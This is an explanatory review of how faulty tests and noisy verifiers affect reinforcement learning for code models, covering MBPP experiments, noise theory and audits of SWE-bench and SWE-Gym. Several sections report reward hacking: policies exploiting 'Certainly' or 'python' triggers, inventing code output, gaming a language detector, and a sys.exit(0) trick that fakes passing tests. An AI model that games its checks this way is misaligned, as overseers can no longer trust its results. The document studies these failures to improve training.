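The distinction matters in the last row, where the Qwen result suggests that weak tests harm performance on the kinds of task where they miss bugs, but the DeepSeek result suggests the opposite. The Llama figure for real bugs is less reliable than the other two because Zhang audited those answers less thoroughly.

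### Limits of Zhang's experiment

The models were small, the programs were short and the training was brief. The published counts imply about 32,000 sampled answers for each model and arm, so each task came up only about three times per run, which left little opportunity to learn a bug specific to one task. A preregistered extension to 800 steps with the DeepSeek and Llama models found no increase in the false positives, but it used the same 250 tasks, and for Llama it had a 63% chance of missing a rise of about four points. Zhang makes no claim about larger models, and he cites experiments in which deliberately injected systematic errors made training stall or collapse.

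The paper is also a preprint by a single author. Zhang decided every disputed case in the audit himself, while language models wrote and ran the code and drafted the text. He reports the weaknesses openly, including two failed attempts to validate the labels before the main experiment, and is releasing the preregistrations and audit records. But the replications with other models share the same author, tasks and most of the method, so they are no substitute for a replication by another group.

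### Tests written by a model

Writing a hundred good tests by hand is slow, and EvalPlus needs a reference solution. A language model can write tests from the problem statement alone, which can be easier than solving the problem because each test needs the right answer for only one input. In *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained one model to write both programs and tests, using a method called CURE.

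For each task, the model writes 16 programs and 16 tests. The software runs every program on these tests and on a set of tests supplied with the task. A program's reward is the number of supplied tests it passes. For grading the model's own tests, a program counts as right only if it passes all the supplied tests.

The reward for a test depends on which programs it accepts. If $W$ programs are wrong and the test accepts $a$ of them, the reward is

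$$R = \begin{cases} W - a & \text{if the test accepts every right program} \\ -a & \text{if it rejects at least one right program} \end{cases}$$

To see the effect, suppose there are eight programs for the second-largest task. Three are right, and five use `sorted(nums)[-2]`.

| Test | Right programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| `second_largest([5, 5, 3]) == 3` | 3 of 3 | 0 of 5 | +5 |
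| `second_largest([1, 2, 3]) == 2` | 3 of 3 | 5 of 5 | 0 |
| `second_largest([5, 5, 3]) == 5` | 0 of 3 | 5 of 5 | −5 |

A simpler reward, which gives a point to any test that all the correct programs pass, would give the first two tests the same score. Wang and colleagues found that training with this simpler reward produced weaker tests. Wrong programs passed correct tests 42.2% of the time, compared with 36.5% under the full reward.

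CURE needs no reference solutions, but it still depends on the tests supplied with the 4,500 competition problems in its training set. In their survey *LLM-Based Test Generation*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) stress that a method without reference code can still rely on reference supervision. The supplied tests also limit what the test writer can learn. If the supplied tests were the three weak ones from the second-largest example, all eight programs would count as right. $W$ would be zero, and even the test that exposes the bug would receive no reward.

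Training improved the models' tests more than their programs. On MBPP, a set of simple programming tasks, the share of generated tests that were correct rose from 35.8% to 79.4% for a model with 7 billion parameters, and from 72.8% to 91.6% for one with 14 billion. Their accuracy at writing programs rose from 66.3% to 70.2% and from 76.3% to 78.5%, respectively. After training, the larger model's tests were still wrong about 8% of the time on MBPP and 18% of the time on problems from the competition site Codeforces.

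Using many tests can compensate for some of these errors. Wang and colleagues define

$$\mu = p_u(1 - p_{01}) - (1 - p_u)\,p_{00}$$

where $p_u$ is the probability that a generated test is correct, $p_{01}$ is the probability that a wrong program passes a correct test, and $p_{00}$ is the probability that it passes an incorrect one. They prove that if $\mu$ is positive, a right program becomes almost certain to pass more tests than a wrong one as the number of tests grows. With $p_u = 0.9$, $p_{01} = 0.4$ and $p_{00} = 0.1$, for example, $\mu$ is 0.53. But the proof treats the tests as independent draws with the same error rates. If the model misreads a task, most of its tests may contain the same misunderstanding. For that task $\mu$ can be negative, and adding tests then makes it *more* likely that the wrong program wins.

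The most direct comparison of generated tests with supplied ones comes from Wang and colleagues, who used a trained 4-billion-parameter model to write tests. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model for 150 steps with these tests as the reward, and trained another copy with supplied tests. They describe the two models' improvements as comparable, both in writing programs and in writing tests. This is promising because the second stage of training needed no supplied tests, but the test writer had already learned from them. The comparison also covers only one model, and no margin was set in advance for what counts as comparable. Zhang's two arms finished only 0.20 points apart although their tests differed greatly, so similar scores after a short training run are weak evidence that two sets of tests label programs equally well.

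## How much error in the labels training tolerates

The effect of MBPP's natural errors is hard to measure because finding the wrong verdicts takes a long audit. Several research groups have avoided this problem by deliberately corrupting the verdicts of a verifier they trust, so they know what kind of error they added and how much. They then train a policy on the corrupted verdicts and score it with the original verifier.

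### Flipping the verdicts of a whole group

The easiest case to work out is a verifier that, with probability $p$, swaps passes and fails for every answer in a group. The earlier group of eight had three right answers and five wrong ones. After a swap, the right answers have a reward of 0 and the wrong ones have a reward of 1. The mean reward rises from 0.375 to 0.625, and the standard deviation stays at 0.484. Each right answer now has an advantage of (0 − 0.625)/0.484 = −1.29, and each wrong one has +0.77.

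These are the correct advantages with their signs reversed, and the same happens in any group. A swap turns $r_i$ into $1 - r_i$ and the mean $m$ into $1 - m$, so the numerator $r_i - m$ becomes $-(r_i - m)$, while the spread of the rewards doesn't change. The group keeps its clean advantage $\hat{A}_i$ with probability $1-p$ and gets $-\hat{A}_i$ with probability $p$, so the expected advantage is

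$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{A}'_i] = (1-p)\hat{A}_i + p(-\hat{A}_i) = (1-2p)\hat{A}_i$$

| Flip probability $p$ | $1-2p$ | Expected advantage, right answer | Expected advantage, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | +1.03 | −0.62 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | +0.52 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With 30% of groups flipped, the average update still points in the right direction, at 40% of its clean strength. But no single group gets a 40% update. Each gets either the correct update or its exact opposite, so the policy learns only because the errors cancel over many groups. (The result also ignores clipping, a limit that GRPO puts on how far one batch can move the policy.)

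Flipping each verdict independently has the same effect on expected rewards as flipping whole groups, but a different effect on advantages, because GRPO normalizes each group after the errors have occurred. Suppose all eight answers in a group are wrong. Flipping the whole group makes them all pass, which still gives no update. With independent flips at 10%, the verifier has a 57% chance of accepting at least one answer, and if it accepts exactly one, that wrong answer gets an advantage of +2.65.

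### Flipped verdicts on MBPP

Plesner and colleagues tested whole-group flips on MBPP with Qwen3 8B. They trained the model on 374 tasks and validated it on 90 others. The reward was the share of a task's three tests that a program passed, and the software drew new flips each time a task came up. Each score below is an average of two evaluations late in training, over three to six runs per setting. The untrained model scored 0.487.

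| Groups flipped | Mean score | Difference from clean (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.890 | n/a | n/a |
| 10% | 0.884 | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
| 20% | 0.884 | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 30% | 0.870 | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | 0.806 | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |
| 50% | 0.355 | −53.5 | −107.3 to +0.3 |

The losses look small when up to 30% of the verdicts are flipped, although the intervals allow for larger ones. Some of the improvement may also have little to do with programming. An answer without a code block got a penalty of −0.25, and early answers often ran out of space before they reached any code. The flips did not affect this penalty, so the policy could learn to finish its answers even when the verdicts on its programs were very noisy.

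The April 2026 version of this paper said that training tolerates up to 15% noise, and it advised developers to favour a verifier's precision over its recall. The current version withdraws both conclusions, stating that the data do not establish a general threshold or show that precision should be preferred.

The advice on precision fails because of how the researchers produced unequal error rates. For each group of answers, the software turned all passes into fails with probability equal to the false negative rate and, independently, all fails into passes with probability equal to the false positive rate. If only one of these changes happens, every answer in the group gets the same verdict and there is no update. With rates of 50% and 15%, a group therefore keeps its correct advantages 42.5% of the time, has them reversed 7.5% of the time and gives no signal the other 50%, regardless of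 which is the false positive rate. The two versions of this setting scored 0.860 and 0.886, but they are practically the same experiment, so the 2.6-point gap mainly shows how much single runs vary.

### Youden's J

For a verifier whose two error rates differ, the counterpart of $1-2p$ is Youden's J, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate:

$$J = \mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR} = 1 - \mathrm{FNR} - \mathrm{FPR}$$

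A verifier's J is $\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$, or equivalently $1 - \text{FNR} - \text{FPR}$, where TPR is the true positive rate (recall), FNR is the false negative rate and FPR is the false positive rate. A perfect verifier has a J of 1. A verifier that decides by coin flip or accepts every answer has a J of 0, and one that accepts a larger share of wrong answers than of right ones has a negative J. If both error rates are $p$, J is $1-2p$.

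In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) argue that the sign of J decides whether training succeeds. A right answer earns a reward with probability TPR and a wrong one with probability FPR, so J is the gap between their expected rewards. GRPO divides this by the standard deviation of the rewards, $\sigma$. If $b$ is the probability that the policy answers a prompt wrongly, the simplest version of their model is

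$$\frac{db}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,b^2(1-b)^2$$

where $t$ is training time and $\eta$ is the learning rate. As long as $b$ is strictly between 0 and 1, every factor after the minus sign except J is positive. A positive J therefore reduces wrong answers, a negative J increases them, and a J of zero leaves them unchanged on average. In this model, even a very noisy verifier eventually brings $b$ down to zero if J is positive, so errors affect the rate of learning but not its "fate".

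To test this, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems, flipping each verdict independently at fixed rates. They did five runs per setting.

| J | FPR | FNR | Problems solved (%) | Change from untrained model (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8 | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6 | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0 | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6 | +1.8 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4 | +0.6 |
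| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16 | −12.6 |

The signs match the prediction. The claim about fate remains open because training stopped after 1,410 steps, when the noisy runs were well behind the clean one. Rad and colleagues say they take no position on where the runs would have ended.

The two settings with a J of 0.3 suggest that false negatives do less harm than false positives. Rad and colleagues say this supports the convergence rates in their theory, but those rates describe the end of training and are better for a verifier with no false negatives, which did worse. The equation fits better at the start of training. For a prompt that the model solves 13% of the time, $J/\sigma$ is about 1.6 with only false negatives and 0.7 with only false positives. The second figure is lower because most answers are wrong, and accepting 70% of the wrong ones adds a lot of noise.

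### Correcting for known error rates

If developers know the error rates, they can try to undo the errors. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two ways to do this. The backward correction replaces the observed reward $r$ with

$$\hat{r} = \frac{r - \mathrm{FPR}}{1 - \mathrm{FPR} - \mathrm{FNR}}$$

For a verifier that misjudges 10% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, the corrected reward is 0.9/0.8 = 1.125 for an accepted answer and −0.1/0.8 = −0.125 for a rejected one. A right answer then receives 0.9 × 1.125 − 0.1 × 0.125 = 1 on average, and a wrong one receives 0.1 × 1.125 − 0.9 × 0.125 = 0, as they would with a perfect verifier. Because the correction divides by J, a small J magnifies the noise along with the signal.

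The forward correction needs only the false negative rate (FNR). It multiplies the update from an accepted answer by FNR and the update from a rejected one by FNR − 1, which here gives weights of 0.1 and −0.9. Right answers then have an average weight of zero, and wrong ones have an average weight of −0.8. Training therefore lowers the probability of wrong answers, which raises the total probability of right answers by the same amount.

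Neither correction has any effect if GRPO then normalizes the group as usual, because 1.125 and −0.125, or 0.1 and −0.9, give the same advantages as 1 and 0. Cai and colleagues therefore skip normalization and use the corrected values directly. Their corrected and uncorrected runs thus also differ in normalization, which may account for some of the gains.

One experiment tested the forward correction on mathematics with a real rule-based checker, which often rejects correct answers written in an unexpected form. A small language model rechecked a sample of the rejected answers to estimate the false negative rate. The correction raised the four policies' average scores over six benchmarks by 1.4 to 2.4 points. Using a language model as the only verifier gave worse results than the uncorrected checker in every case, and the Llama policy's score fell from 12.6% before training to 8.7% after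 it.

Another of their experiments is hard to reconcile with the sign rule. They accepted 20% of wrong answers and rejected either 5% or 45% of right ones, depending on the format, so J was positive for every format, at either 0.75 or 0.35. Uncorrected training nevertheless lowered the average from 20.3% to 17.6%, while the two corrections raised it to 31.2% and 31.9%. The verdict depended on the exact text of the answer, so identical answers always got the same verdict.

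### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) directly compared random and systematic errors. They trained two models for 500 steps on new arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which a program can compute the exact answer. They used DAPO, the GRPO variant that discards groups of answers that all receive the same reward. The table gives the percentage of 500 further problems that each policy solved.

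| Verifier error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers with a common formula marker | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
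| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors mostly delayed learning, although OLMo was still 13.5 points behind when half its right answers were rejected at random. Systematic false negatives also delayed learning, because a policy can learn to avoid whatever the verifier wrongly rejects. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, its false negative rate started near 100%. Qwen switched to Chinese and then learned the arithmetic, while OLMo added repetitive English words that caused errors in the language detector.

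Systematic false positives did more harm because the policy could learn to produce them. With the "Certainly" trigger, it began its answers with "Certainly!" and then worked through the sum, usually correctly. Once nearly every answer contained the word, nearly every answer passed, so the answers within each group got the same label and learning stalled.

The "python" trigger caused a collapse because the policy wrote Python-like code in place of an ordinary solution and, since nothing ran the code, invented its output. In one example it gave −33.054 for the sum above, which is 79.637. At the start of training, an ordinary attempt earned a reward only about a fifth of the time, while an answer containing "python" always did, so the policy learned to write imitation code instead of doing the arithmetic.

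This verifier never rejected a right answer, so its true positive rate was always 1 and J could not fall below zero, but accuracy still collapsed. The sign rule assumes that a verifier is equally likely to accept any wrong answer, and this one always accepted one kind of wrong answer.

To predict which triggers do harm, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's conditional advantage as the average advantage that answers containing it would receive from a perfect verifier. It is positive if those answers are right more often than the others in their groups. They then trained about 60 policies, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Four of them illustrate the pattern:

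| Phrase | Share of untrained answers | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

"To the result" occurs naturally in worked sums, so rewarding it did limited damage. "Reason step by" was part of the prompt, and the policy came to repeat the prompt instead of answering. "Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage but was rarer, and the policy learned the task without adopting the phrase.

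The verifier's overall error rate predicted these outcomes poorly. A verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer errors at first than one that accepted them on both sides, but the policies trained with it did worse. When the "python" trigger worked only 80% of the time, the policy did not collapse completely, and at 50% it no longer exploited the trigger. Using the perfect verifier at one step in ten largely repaired the plateaus, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it at every second step.

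### Why MBPP's natural errors did so little harm

MBPP's incomplete tests are systematic too, yet in Zhang's experiment training on them lowered scores by at most 0.75 points on average, most likely because they are harder to exploit. A single word worked on every arithmetic problem, whereas `sorted(nums)[-2]` passes only where the tests happen to leave out repeated numbers, and learning it does not help with the next task. Similarly, Egashira and colleagues found that learning was mostly just delayed when a verifier accepted wrong answers of a certain length, which is hard to hit reliably. By the same reasoning, a call to `sys.exit(0)` that makes the test software report a pass would be much more dangerous than a missing test, since it works on any task.

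The results also differ less than they appear to, because Zhang's policies had little room to improve. On arithmetic, clean training added 65 points for Qwen, and the "Certainly" trigger reduced that gain by about a third. In Zhang's experiment, a third of the gain would be between 0.5 and 1 point, which is about the smallest loss the experiment could detect.

The length of training may also matter, but the number of steps alone does not explain the difference. The arithmetic policies had learned to exploit the tolerance for near misses by about step 50, and Zhang trained for 400 steps. However, Zhang's policies trained on each task only about three times. Plesner and colleagues' policies trained on each task about 33 times, but the errors changed each time. Neither experiment shows what happens when a policy trains on the same faulty test dozens of times.

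Model size is a less convincing explanation. Egashira and colleagues found the same pattern in models with 1.7, 7 and 32 billion parameters, and the smallest is close in size to Zhang's. But the starting model does matter. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so using that word as the trigger had no effect on it.

Bad verdicts can also harm training on MBPP. Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language models that read each program and predicted whether it would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's best score was 0.871, compared with 0.900 for clean training. With a 4-billion-parameter judge it peaked at 0.704 and then declined, while the judge's own scores kept rising. The researchers did only one run per judge and did not establish what the policy had learned to exploit. Still, a judging model can have a weakness that works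 on every task, like a "python" trigger, and this is also a risk when a model judges whether a source supports a claim.

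## Bug fixes in real software labelled by the project's tests

Each MBPP task is to write one short function, but most programming work involves changing existing software. To train models for this work, developers collect bug fixes from open-source projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model works as an agent that reads and edits files and runs commands over many turns, then submits its changes as a patch. The label comes from tests that the project's own programmers wrote.

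The format comes from SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark that draws its problems from 12 Python projects. Training sets such as SWE-Gym use the same format, so the faults that auditors find in the benchmarks are likely to affect training labels too.

### From a merged change to a training task

One SWE-Gym task comes from moto, a Python library that imitates Amazon Web Services (AWS) so that programmers can test their code without the real service. Someone reported that moto raised no error when a program removed a permission that didn't exist, whereas AWS raises a `ResourceNotFoundException`. A programmer fixed this in a pull request (a proposed set of changes), and the maintainers merged it into the official code.

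Dataset builders turn a merged change like this into a task in five steps:

1. They use the text of the bug report, which GitHub calls an issue, as the prompt.
2. They restore the repository, the project's full set of files, to its state just before the fix.
3. They put the repository in a container, an isolated environment with the right versions of Python and other software, so that the tests run under the same conditions every time.
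4. They split the pull request in two. The changes to the program become the reference fix, or gold patch, and the changes to the test files become hidden tests, which the agent never sees.
5. They run the project's tests with and without the gold patch. Tests that fail without it and pass with it are called fail-to-pass tests, and they check that the bug is gone. Tests that pass both times are called pass-to-pass tests, and they check that a patch hasn't broken anything else. A test that removes an *existing* permission from moto, for example, would be a pass-to-pass test.

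When the agent submits a patch, the grading software applies it to the repository and runs both groups of tests. The reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. Agents sometimes pass by exploiting the grading setup instead of fixing the bug, so builders have to secure the container.

Builders usually accept a task once they confirm that the gold patch passes the tests and the original code fails them. This proves only that one solution can pass. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) sets a higher standard, under which the tests should pass every patch that satisfies the instructions and fail all others. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes discarding tasks that failed further validation, because a task can run without errors and still have a prompt too vague for an agent to solve it the way the tests expect.

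### How a correct fix can fail

In simplified form, moto's fail-to-pass test makes two checks:

```python
assert error.code == "ResourceNotFoundException"
assert error.message == "No policy is associated with the given resource."
```

The issue gives the name of the exception but not the message. An agent that raises the exception with the message "Permission not found" has fixed the reported bug, but its patch fails the second check and earns no reward. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had the model Qwen3.5-9B attempt this task eight times, and it never succeeded. After they added a sentence with the required message to the prompt, it succeeded seven times out of eight.

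The second check is reasonable for moto, since programmers may want its messages to match those of AWS, but it is a bad training label because the agent had no way of knowing the wording. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026), such mismatches can arise because programmers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular change, not to define what every solution must do.

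The missing detail can also be a name or a whole feature. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, whose tests import a function called `get_annotation`. That name doesn't appear in the issue, so an equivalent patch that gives the function another name fails. In a task from the mathematics library SymPy, the pull request fixed three issues but the prompt describes only one. Models often fixed the bug in the prompt but failed the tests for the other two.

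### Audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

The pylint and SymPy tasks had both passed a human review. In 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers examine each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems and kept the 500 that seemed sound. OpenAI presented them in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) as a more reliable version of the benchmark.

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these 500 problems, chosen because its model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation, as in the pylint task. In 18.8%, they checked for features missing from the prompt, as in the SymPy task. Another 5.1% had different faults.

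Problems that a strong model keeps failing are more likely than others to have bad tests, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. But it amounts to 82 problems, so at least 16% of the 500 are flawed. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had earlier estimated that 5 to 10% of the benchmark was flawed.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks and adds human-written requirements to each issue. It then audited the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them for two separate reviews. In one, AI agents investigated each flagged task several times with access to its repository, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). In the other, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30%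 of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The engineers named tests that let incomplete fixes pass as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

Dan and colleagues reviewed the same 731 tasks, repairing 391 and discarding 89, so 480 (66%) needed some task-specific change. Their revised version, released in October 2026, has 642 tasks. The table counts each task once, under its main fault.

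| Fault | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instructions leave out | 119 | 22 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Instructions give away part of the solution or the tests | 18 | 4 |
| Tests miss part of the change or check incidental details | 1 | 33 |
| Grading software or container is faulty | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

The 66% is higher than OpenAI's 30% mainly because it includes many repairs to the grading software. In 223 tasks, the only task-specific change was to grading files, such as a script that ran a project's entire test suite when the task needed only a small part. Unstated requirements and contradictions together account for 156 tasks, or 21%.

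For the final round of repairs, 23 engineers spent 404 hours checking every fault that automated audits had flagged. They corrected the instructions rather than the tests. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the gold patch, then wrote a solution from the new instructions, and the repair counted only if that solution passed the hidden tests. This is good evidence that the new instructions are sufficient, and results from models support it. Of the 27 tasks with repaired instructions, 18 had not been solved by any model setup that Dan and colleagues tried on the old version. All the leading models now solve 15 of those 18.

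### The audit of SWE-Gym

SWE-Gym matters more directly for training because developers use its tests as rewards. Zhang and colleagues audited it in October 2026 using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, each running in its developer's coding agent.

Both models rated every assertion in the fail-to-pass tests. An assertion is a single check, such as the one on moto's error message. The models could see the issue, the relevant code and the gold patch, but not how often any model had solved the task. If either model flagged an assertion, each family's coding agent wrote what the researchers call a witness, a patch that follows the issue but differs from the gold patch in the detail the assertion checks. For moto, a witness raises the right exception with a different message. The agent then ran the hidden tests on its witness. A task counted as faulty if a witness failed a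 flagged assertion but the family that wrote it considered it a reasonable solution. In 374 less clear cases, each family also reviewed the other's witness and the two debated the verdict. This second review cleared 171 tasks.

| Stage of the audit | Tasks |
|---|---|
| All of SWE-Gym | 2,438 |
| Usable tasks without duplicates | 2,265 |
| Assertions judged, after checks of the container and the prompt | 2,001 |
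| Tests reject a valid fix | 1,091 |
| Confirmed by both model families | 963 |
| Upheld by only one family | 128 |
| Released after repairs and removals | 1,087 |

By this count, 55% of the 2,001 judged tasks have a test that rejects valid fixes. In about half of these tasks, the tests require behaviour that the issue doesn't ask for. Requirements for unspecified interfaces, exact strings and arbitrary design choices each appear in about a fifth, and a task can have several of these faults.

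Running a witness proves that the test rejects it, but whether the witness should have passed is still a model's opinion. Both families examined the same witnesses in only 85 of the 963 confirmed cases. In another 810, each family judged only its own witness, although both witnesses failed the same test.

Two of the researchers checked a sample of assertions without seeing the models' verdicts. Both agreed that the issue and the repository left the required detail open for 33 of 45 flagged assertions. Of 30 unflagged assertions, one researcher judged three to be open and the other judged one. If 33 out of 45 held for all 1,091 tasks flagged as faulty, about 800 of them, or 40% of the tasks judged, would reject valid fixes. This estimate is rough because the sample was small and did not represent all the tasks equally, but it suggests that 55% may be too high. The audit probably missed few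 faulty tasks, since a closer look at 79 randomly chosen tasks that it had cleared found faults in two.

The researchers tried to repair 588 tasks by adding the missing requirement to the prompt without revealing the solution, and 184 of the repairs passed their checks. On 154 repaired tasks, Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in an average of 2.1 more of its eight attempts per task. Its average did not change when it retried 92 unrepaired tasks. This supports the verdicts, although an added requirement can also act as a hint. In one task, the requirement had to name the function that the test calls, which also told the agent where to make the fix.

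### Which faulty tests affect training

The faulty tests are concentrated in tasks that look hard. Among 512 sampled tasks with their original prompts and tests, 74% of those that Qwen3.5-9B never solved in eight attempts had a test that rejects valid fixes and that the researchers could not repair, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. Counting only verdicts that both model families confirmed, the figures are 68% and 13%. The pattern does not depend on the models' judgment, because human annotators from an earlier project had marked 61% and 21% of the tasks in these groups as having tests or patches that went beyond the issue.

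Many developers already drop tasks that their model never solves, but this does little to stop faulty tasks from affecting training. GRPO learns only from groups of answers with mixed rewards, and tasks that the model never solves rarely produce such groups. When Zhang and colleagues trained on the 512 tasks, the 57 faulty ones that the model had never solved made up 11.1% of all groups but only 0.9% of those with mixed rewards. The faulty tasks that the model sometimes solved made up 19.5% of the groups with mixed rewards, and dropping never-solved tasks does not remove them.

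In one task from the data library pandas, the model must add a warning that pandas will stop accepting JSON text in a certain form. The issue doesn't specify the wording, but the hidden test requires the project's exact sentence. All eight answers in one group added a warning. Two used the official sentence and passed, while four others failed only because of the wording. Under Dr. GRPO, the variant used here, the two passing answers have an advantage of +0.75 and all the others −0.25, so training favours the official sentence over equally good warnings. The model may have memorised that sentence. OpenAI found that leading models could reproduce gold patches or exact details of the prompts for some SWE-bench Verified problems, and that this helped them pass tests with unstated requirements.

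### Training on filtered, audited and repaired tasks

To see whether better labels lead to a better policy, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on four sets of 512 tasks. The original set left SWE-Gym's prompts and tests unchanged. The filtered set replaced the 77 original tasks that the model never solved with tasks it sometimes solved. The audited set matched the original in difficulty but included only tasks that had passed the audit, some after repair. The fourth set was the audited one with extra tests to catch wrong patches. The researchers ran GRPO for 80 steps with three random seeds per set, then tested the policies on projects not used in training.

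| Training set | SWE-bench Verified (%) | SWE-bench Pro V2 (%) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 57.2 | 53.8 | n/a |
| Original | 60.2 | 53.5 | +1.4 |
| Filtered | 61.3 | 51.4 | +0.9 |
| Audited | 62.6 | 56.2 | +3.9 |
| Audited, with extra tests | 62.6 | 57.3 | +4.5 |

Training runs on the audited tasks gained an average of 2.4 points more than runs on the original tasks on SWE-bench Verified, and 2.7 points more on SWE-bench Pro. These figures are uncertain because each set had only three runs, and the two sets' results overlap on each benchmark. When scores are averaged over both benchmarks, though, every run on the audited set gained more than every run on the original set. The filtered set's result depends heavily on one poor run. Without that run, its average gain would rise from 0.9 points to 2.3, more than the original set's gain but still less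 than the audited set's.

On a separate set of 100 problems, the policies had similar scores for the first 40 steps, so a shorter experiment would have shown little benefit from the audit. The policies trained on the original tasks peaked at 52.5% at step 30 and fell to 48.0% by step 80, while those trained on audited tasks finished at 53.0%.

The result mainly shows the effect of replacing faulty tasks, because only 42 of the 512 audited tasks had repaired prompts. It also doesn't isolate the effect of correct labels, because even the hardest tasks in the audited set were solvable and so produced more groups with mixed rewards.

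### Tests that accept wrong fixes

A project's tests can also be too lenient. Zhang and colleagues collected 1,854 distinct patches that passed the tests on the audited tasks. For 26.1% of them, both model families judged the patch wrong and a script confirmed that it changed behaviour shared by the original code and the gold patch. One such patch, for pandas, ignored an option called `into`. If these verdicts are right, the tests' precision was at most 74%. It could be much lower, because another 37.3% of the patches remained undecided.

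The researchers turned some of these scripts into 493 extra tests for 143 of the 512 tasks. The extra tests caught about a quarter of the wrong patches that passed in training, but adding them to the audited set brought no clear improvement (last row of the table). The benchmarks also use projects' own tests, so they might not show an improvement even if the policy did learn to write fewer wrong patches.

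Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic-SWE*, did find a benefit from stronger tests. They examined 17,861 tasks from three other training sets, all of which had passed the usual check with the gold patch. For 5,351 of them, an AI agent could write a plausible but wrong patch that passed the tests. They strengthened the tests for 4,889 of these tasks, then trained one copy of Qwen3.5-4B with the old tests and another on the same tasks with the new ones. The model trained with the new tests solved 59.1% of SWE-bench Verified problems after 200 steps, while the one trained with the old tests never exceeded 55.5% in 350 steps.

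The most likely reason for the different results is that every task in this experiment had a known weakness and received stronger tests, whereas Zhang and colleagues added tests to only 28% of their tasks. The same reason may explain why weak tests did so little harm on MBPP, where the audit had flagged 77 of the 250 training tasks. But Liu and colleagues ran most settings only once, so part of their gain could be due to chance.

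They also compared training on 7,500 tasks whose prompt, tests and gold patch agreed, in some cases after they rewrote the prompt, with training on 7,500 tasks that had failed this check. The policy trained on the consistent tasks scored higher on SWE-bench Verified at all five points they compared. The gain from checking an ordinary training set would probably be smaller, because it mixes both kinds of task.

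### What passing tests leaves unmeasured

A project may reject a patch that fixes the bug and passes every test. In *Research Update* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large open-source projects and passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the patches by hand and found none that a maintainer could merge without further work.

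| Problem found in review | Patches that failed the tests (11) | Patches that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few new tests | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

Problems other than those with the main function were about as common in passing patches as in failing ones, although four passing patches are too few for precise percentages. The reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes to finish a passing patch, compared with the 1.3 hours the original programmer had spent on an average issue.

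In the larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, along with 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with 34% of its patches accepted would therefore score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have turned down about half of the patches that passed the tests. On average, the models' adjusted scores were 24 percentage points lower than their test scores.

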